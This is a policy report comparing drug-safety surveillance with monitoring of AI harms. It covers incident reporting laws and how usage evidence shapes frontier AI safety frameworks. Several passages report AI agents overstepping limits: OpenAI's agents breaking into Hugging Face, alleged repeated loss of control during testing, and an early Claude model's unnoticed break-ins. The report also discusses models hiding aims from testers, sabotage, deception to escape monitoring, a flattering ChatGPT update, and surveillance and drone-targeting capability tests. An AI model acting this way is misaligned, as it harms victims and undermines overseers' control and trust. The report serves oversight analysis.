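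The same review describes an Australian hospital where 71.6% of severe skin reactions were reported. Reporting rates vary too much for a single number to correct for under-reporting. Thirty reports would mean 500 cases if 94% went unreported, but only about 42 at the Australian hospital's rate.

If people reported the same share of every kind of problem, the missing reports would cancel out of the PRR. But publicity makes people more likely to report the problem it covers. Suppose the invented model is no worse than the others and would normally have received 12 complaints about false claims. A newspaper story that made its users two and a half times as likely to report the problem would raise the number to 30 and produce the whole signal.

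Something like this happened with dabigatran, a blood thinner that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2010. The agency soon received an unusually large number of reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known this for decades and had little reason to report it. In 2012 the FDA announced that insurance records showed bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain on dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and gut. The reports had rightly drawn attention to bleeding, but they did not reliably show which drug was safer.

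Calculating a rate requires a denominator, which for a medicine might be the number of patients or doses. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared two sources of data on reactions to the same eye drops. It divided the number of voluntary reports by the number of daily doses sold. It also divided the number of reactions found in a study that followed patients by the number of daily doses used. The gap between the two rates estimates under-reporting. An AI company could do the same by comparing complaints per million conversations with the rate of problems that a classifier finds in a random sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have the data for this.

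### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

In active surveillance, investigators look for harms without waiting for anyone to report them. The 2012 dabigatran analysis used a pilot version of Sentinel, a system that Congress had told the FDA to create in 2007, partly because of Vioxx. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that might, for example, count hospital stays for bleeding among people who had just started one of two drugs. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and sends back summary results, so the agency doesn't need to collect patients' medical histories.

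A regulator could copy this design for AI. For example, it could write one classifier to detect when a model falsely claims to have finished a task. Every developer would run the classifier on a random sample of its traffic and report, for each version of each model, how many conversations it checked and how many cases it found. Private conversations would stay with the developers, and the regulator could estimate how often the problem occurs, which it can't do from complaints alone.

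Monitoring AI use would differ from Sentinel in two important ways. An insurer's records show that a patient went to hospital, while a chat record usually ends before anything happens to the user. The companies that hold Sentinel's data also don't make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be checking the safety of its own product, so a regulator would need some way to audit the sample and the grader. The sample would still leave out customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping their data.

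Stein and colleagues address part of this problem in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They want governments to make monitoring "interconnected" by linking different kinds of information, such as how people use a model and what harm follows, and by connecting the findings to specific measures that reduce the risk. They argue that governments have to take the lead because civil society groups have limited capacity and companies have little incentive to share what they know.

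Linking records would have shown far more than either side knew in the Tumbler Ridge case. But it would be an extraordinary intrusion for a government to routinely link people's private conversations to their medical or police files. A more modest option would be to ask people already being treated, for example for a first episode of psychosis, whether they would donate their chat history.

### Incident databases and their counts

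*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, recommended adverse event reporting as a critical first step towards using data to judge rules. It drew examples from drugs, vaccines and aviation. In aviation, people who report safety problems can get limited protection from punishment. Similar protection could matter a great deal for AI, because a company penalized for every problem it finds has a reason to look less carefully.

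The report also mentions the AI Incidents Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development built to track incidents through news coverage. The AI Incident Database, an older collection that volunteers and researchers maintain, also draws mostly on press reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

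These collections are good places to find examples, but the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The totals also depend on what editors count as one incident, since a single entry might describe a chatbot's wrong answer to one person or a fault that affected millions. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and few of them will appear in a newspaper.

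California now runs an official reporting system. The state emergency services office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports. The page does not include the number of reports received. The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written monitoring or reporting duties into law, but several do not yet apply.

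| Rules | When they apply | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
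| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The EU AI Act comes closest to drug regulation. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, will have to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The company will also have to report serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules when it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2028 for AI built into products that safety laws already cover.

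Developers of the most capable general-purpose models are already required to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, details how to do this. It includes monitoring after release and sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. The July amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should give one regulator information about both the model and the products.

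California's law has a much narrower purpose. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

1. Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
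4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm a model causes by giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A harm like thalidomide's would fall outside it, because thalidomide caused thousands of separate injuries. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would also fall outside it. The law therefore works more like an emergency line than a system for detecting signals, which needs many reports of milder problems.

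The limits of this approach became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the threshold for reporting. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under a different law, which covers unfair business practices. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

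No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If the figure is right, a company could have dozens of near misses without having to report any of them under SB 53. Some drug companies have disguised the nature of reactions they reported to regulators, so a duty to report also needs someone with the power to check the reports.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same definitions as SB 53 but a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, though the law does not apply until January. Illinois has passed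 a similar law that starts in 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes.

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymous, combined information each year, with New York starting in 2028. Officials can still pass reports to other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and it could keep details of an attack from other attackers. But outside researchers helped establish the dangers of Vioxx, and they could not do similar work on AI with only combined yearly information.

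California may widen its AI rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations that include broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's life, but these are not yet law.

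The argument for a high reporting threshold is that too many minor reports would make the serious ones hard to find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the main choices California has to make, and also calls for the state to receive enough information about serious incidents. Drug regulators handle this by requiring companies to report serious, unexpected reactions quickly and letting them put many of the others in periodic summaries. AI laws could similarly set a deadline of hours or days for reporting emergencies and require a quarterly table of smaller failures.

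### Where AI differs from a medicine

A drug's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but AI developers replace their models every few months and change them in between, so a model may be gone before enough reports accumulate to show a signal. The harm from Vioxx became apparent in the placebo trial only after about 18 months of use, and few people will use one version of a chatbot for that long. Analysts who separate reports by version may have too few for each one, but combining them may lead analysts to blame a new model for an old one's faults.

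AI also has no equivalent of a dose. Doctors become more suspicious of a drug if reactions are more common at larger doses. Analysts could count messages or hours of use instead, but an hour of debugging is not the same exposure as an hour of talking about suicide. People also choose their own exposure, which made the trial of ChatGPT and loneliness hard to interpret.

Most patients who have a bad reaction to a drug were trying to take it correctly, although people also misuse medicines, as the history of opioids shows. Many AI harms come from people who intend to cause harm and change their methods when a developer bans them. A fall in reports could mean that a safeguard worked or that attackers found a way around the monitoring. For these cases, investigators who trace networks of accounts are probably a better model than drug safety officers.

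Even what counts as a case of harm is uncertain. Two doctors can usually agree that a patient has had a stroke, but the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed. Other researchers apply their own rubrics for terms such as "disempowerment" and "sycophancy", so one company's rate may not be comparable with another's.

However, AI developers have more detailed evidence than drug investigators do. A prescription record shows that someone collected tablets, but it may not show whether they took them. A chat record contains every word the model wrote, in order, along with the user's replies. If a user complains that an agent falsely claimed to have finished a job, staff can often look up what the agent did.

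AI developers can also repeat the event. When doctors suspect a drug, one of the best clues is whether the symptoms go away when the patient stops taking it and return when they start again, but it is rarely ethical to give someone a dangerous drug twice. A developer can run the same conversation a thousand times on both the old model and the new one without involving a patient. This can establish that an update caused a behaviour, though showing that the behaviour harmed anyone would still take something like a randomised trial.

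Developers could run such trials more cheaply than drug companies because they can release an update to a random group of users first. They would need a better outcome measure than thumbs-up ratings, and an experiment on people in distress would need consent and ethical review.

Total use, the denominator needed to calculate incident rates, is technically much easier to measure for AI than for medicines, because developers can count sessions by model and product even if they can't read some of the conversations. But SB 53 requires incident reports to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If lawmakers also required the model's version and the number of comparable sessions, the state could begin to calculate incident rates as well as respond to emergencies.

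## Whether usage evidence has changed the risks that frameworks track

Incident data helps only if somebody acts on it. When an AI developer finds a harm in real use, its staff can respond at four levels:

1. They ban the accounts responsible, as Anthropic did with the spam network that Clio found.
2. They change a safeguard, for example by training a classifier to block similar requests.
3. They add a test, so that staff check new models for the problem.
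4. They add a risk to the list in the company's frontier safety framework, or remove one.

The first three responses are routine. In August 2025, Anthropic said it regularly updated its usage policy and classifiers based on how people were using its models. The fourth response is rarer. It matters because a tracked risk gets a danger threshold and regular assessments.

To show that usage evidence changed a framework, we would need three things: the evidence came first, the developer cited it, and the list of tracked risks then changed. No published change by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind meets all three conditions. These come closest:

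| Change | Did evidence come first? | Did the developer cite it? | Did the list change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Yes | No, it cited its own research | Yes |
| OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic lists sabotage separately, February 2026 | Partly | No, it cited potential damage | Yes |
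| Anthropic tests surveillance and drone skills, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The second condition is strict, since misuse reports may have influenced staff without anyone recording it. But without that condition almost any change would qualify, because by 2025 there was some evidence of most kinds of misuse.

### Anthropic's change log

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes, and other Anthropic documents explain some of them in more detail. Six versions changed the tracked risks or their thresholds:

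| Version | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added AI that speeds up AI research; stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards | Fast progress could outpace risk assessment; the replication threshold had been a stopgap |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added AI that helps state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
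| 3.0, February 2026 | Made sabotage a separate risk; dropped nuclear and radiological weapons | Sabotage could make a catastrophe much more likely; attackers lack nuclear materials more than knowledge |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold | Readers had found it unclear |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat model better |
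| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold | To capture only progress that is likely to keep accelerating |

None of these reasons concerns how people had used Claude. The experience described in the log is mostly that of running the policy. For example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

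Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run through Claude Code, but version 3.0 of its policy, released three months later, no longer included cyber operations. Mowshowitz noted the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and wondered whether the reason was that Claude would pass every test of dangerous cyber skills. That explanation is only a guess. The change was also smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic had studied cyberattacks without setting a threshold for them.

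In 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models from being copied through distillation, on the grounds that they were not yet dangerous enough to need it. It has since reported distillation campaigns against much stronger models, but no later entry in the change log mentions distillation.

It is harder to tell whether usage evidence prompted the May 2026 change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set the threshold at AI that significantly helps groups such as an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new threshold is AI that can replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and it covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19. That same month, Anthropic's classifier blocked the virology grant application linked to a military research institute. The company may have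 had such users in mind, but it gave no example when it announced the change, and the policy already tracked biological weapons.

Sabotage is the closest Anthropic has come to listing a risk because of usage. The threshold applies to AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, so Anthropic has to consider how people use a model as well as what it can do. Its own staff already used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily when version 3.0 came out. This creates an opportunity for sabotage but is not evidence that any has occurred. Anthropic had also described the scenario by May 2025, as part of its threshold for AI research, so version 3.0 gave an existing concern its own category.

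### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. Version 2, from April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI said it would manage the risk in other ways, including through its misuse investigations, but it did not present those investigations as evidence that the risk was small.

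OpenAI could have made that argument. It had published misuse reports for over a year, and many of the influence operations in them had attracted little attention. If OpenAI had cited these reports, the removal would have met all three conditions. The argument would still have been weak on its own, because a campaign's failure with one model is little evidence of what a more persuasive model could do.

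OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks probably explain the decision better, because a slow shift in public opinion may be neither immediate nor irreversible.

Later that month, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Unlike the political persuasion that people had mostly worried about, flattery usually reinforces what someone already believes. But the update showed that a model could affect many people's judgment at once. OpenAI responded with new tests and stricter launch rules but did not return persuasion to its list of tracked risks.

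Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The term means misusing a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, but it cited no case from its products.

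Within five months, one company removed persuasion from its framework and another added a closely related risk to its own. Both had seen people use their models for influence campaigns. They probably disagreed more about what belongs in a framework than about the evidence.

### Emotional reliance

When OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. The evidence predated the new tests and OpenAI cited it, but the company did not change its Preparedness Framework.

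This fits OpenAI's criteria, because emotional dependence usually develops slowly and people can recover from it. The criteria fit some possible consequences less well, because suicide is irreversible. OpenAI also tests for suicide and self-harm outside the framework.

A bad result on a routine test for emotional reliance could still delay a release, because OpenAI said after the flattery incident that it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. The main difference between a framework and a routine test is that a framework sets danger levels in advance, along with the safeguards the company must have when a model reaches them. With a routine test, the company has more freedom to decide afterwards what result is acceptable.

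### New tests for surveillance and drones

The best example of usage evidence leading to new tests is from September 2026. Anthropic's investigators had found people using Claude for surveillance and weapons software, and its safeguards staff had built classifiers to block requests for weapons work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) then measured how good current models are at such tasks. The company's Frontier Red Team, which did the measuring, said it focused on drones because investigators had found people misusing AI models to work on them.

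Some of the tests measured how well models could identify and locate people:

- Models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, and which people might interest an intelligence agency. The posts were artificial and came from two fictional protest movements. A typical case had about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes on average.
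- Models had to guess where photographs were taken, without any tools. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km. The best human players of a similar game have a median error of 151 km, although they work with different images and can look around the scene.
- Six models tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, with their names removed. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one model came within a kilometre. Anthropic thinks 23 of these were mostly lucky guesses.

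In the other tests, models wrote flight software for simulated drones. Claude Opus 5 did best at hitting a vehicle, with a success rate of 80% in the easiest setting and 20% across all nine settings. No model could reliably handle the hardest settings. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 1.6% of attempts overall.

Software that works well in a simulation may fail on a real drone, and the artificial posts were repetitive and sometimes unnatural. Unlike Anthropic's bioweapons trial, these tests did not compare people working with and without a model, so they do not measure how much a real group would gain. However, the models wrote the drone software without internet access or human help, and Anthropic regards the results as a minimum.

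The misuse cases make up for some of these limits by showing that real groups already find the models useful. The tests add a comparison between models, which a handful of cases cannot provide. In the tests, weaker models fail at drone tasks that stronger ones can do, so future models may do better still.

Anthropic did not announce a new framework category with the tests, and it does not seem to have added one in the following two months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found in mid-November that the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August risk report.

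The framework mentions weapons development as one of several fields where AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. That wording dates from February, before the September report, and Anthropic currently assesses only AI research under this threshold. A small group using Claude as its programmer would fall far short of the threshold.

### Usage evidence within existing categories

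Anthropic uses usage evidence to judge the risks it already tracks, but that evidence has not added a new risk to its list. In its February risk report, the company judged the likelihood of sabotage partly by how people work with AI. It considered serious sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with little oversight, but very unlikely if they are unreliable at complex work and humans closely review everything they do.

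Anthropic also used its experience with released models as evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had been very widely used, and its behaviour had not changed in any major way between testing and release. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that hid their aims during tests, staff would have expected some difference once the model had real opportunities to act on those aims. The lack of a major change is some evidence that Opus 4.6, a similar model, was not deceiving its testers, although a model that always hid its aims successfully would also have shown no change.

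This argument depends on people noticing when something goes wrong. Anthropic monitored much of its staff's use of Claude Code. Employees also had to approve certain commands before Claude could run them, but they had become careless because almost none of the commands were malicious.

Anthropic expected that, even where it did not monitor use outside the company, it would hear about a significant fraction of the most serious incidents from the people affected. This looks optimistic given the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which some of the victims had not noticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out one of them a month before the risk report on that model. Evidence of that break-in was in the company's own records for seven months before staff found it, although a break-in during a test is not the kind of sabotage the report assessed.

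For biological weapons, Anthropic uses evidence from real attackers mainly to assess its defences. Its threat investigations and the jailbreaks that people report for payment help it judge how easily someone could get around the safeguards. In both categories, usage evidence affects how dangerous Anthropic thinks a listed risk is, or how Anthropic guards against that risk.

### A threshold met on expected progress

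Anthropic's threshold for one risk on its list, AI research, can be met without observed evidence. It is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

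normal pace: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale after a year

double pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale after a year

In the August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

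On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, which companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the S-1 statement is about where the company's research is heading, while the safety report is about a single model.

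A company has good reason to act on expectations here, because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produces it, and a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not describe them publicly because of Anthropic's redactions. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but Anthropic has not publicly named such a model.

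The comparison with surveillance and drones is inexact because in November Anthropic was deciding whether a listed risk had reached its threshold, not whether to list a new one. Still, a forecast was enough for the decision on AI research, while documented misuse and a set of worrying test results did not lead to a new category for surveillance or drones.

### How broad a framework should be

In February, Anthropic defended its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few risks is a better way to develop strong safeguards than spreading staff across many, and that some of these safeguards also help against other dangers. Other policies and teams cover the remaining harms, so on this view, leaving surveillance out of the framework is a decision about which team handles it.

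Developers can also learn from many common harms after the first cases appear. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days and then improved its tests. Withdrawing a model would not stop a pandemic that had already begun. A framework is most valuable for harms like this, where the first case may already be a catastrophe.

Anthropic's criteria reflect this argument by giving more weight to threats that are hard to spot early. A harm that shows up clearly in usage data comes with an early warning, which makes it a weaker candidate for the list. Few harms found this way could therefore be expected to become tracked risks, which makes the lack of examples less surprising.

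The main objection is that an early warning is only useful if the company responds strongly enough, and outsiders can judge the response much better for tracked risks. For each tracked risk, Anthropic has to publish its evidence, its safeguards and its assessment of the danger every three to six months. It has no such rule for surveillance. The September misuse report describes the interception system in Mali, but does not fully assess how likely another such system is or how much of this risk Anthropic considers acceptable.

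Anthropic's own statements strengthen the objection. Its article on the September tests quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one built in secret for China's military and security ministry to use in drones and surveillance. Claude models did better than the Chinese models on most of the tests, and Anthropic controls who can use Claude. This weakens one reply the company could make, that its framework has no power over a secret Chinese model.

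Adding surveillance to the list of tracked risks would place few new limits on Anthropic if Mowshowitz is right about version 3.0 of its policy. He argues that the policy contains almost no firm commitments, because Anthropic can change them and decides for itself whether its case for safety is strong enough. He also objects that nothing in the policy automatically stops a release.

It could still give the public more information. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers the risk reports valuable for transparency, though it notes that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Even self-reported information would be useful on misuse, because the company holds most of the evidence.

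Developers could keep their frameworks focused on catastrophes and still use evidence from usage to question which risks they track. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It could similarly promise to reconsider its list of risks whenever it finds serious misuse, and explain in its next risk report why it added a risk or left it out. Developers could also keep a second list, like OpenAI's Research Categories.

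OpenAI's next framework may be the first to meet all three conditions. The company began its current rewrite after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The new version will meet the conditions if OpenAI adds a tracked risk, such as loss of control over its agents, and cites the break-in as a reason. A stricter cybersecurity threshold would not be enough, because OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity risk.
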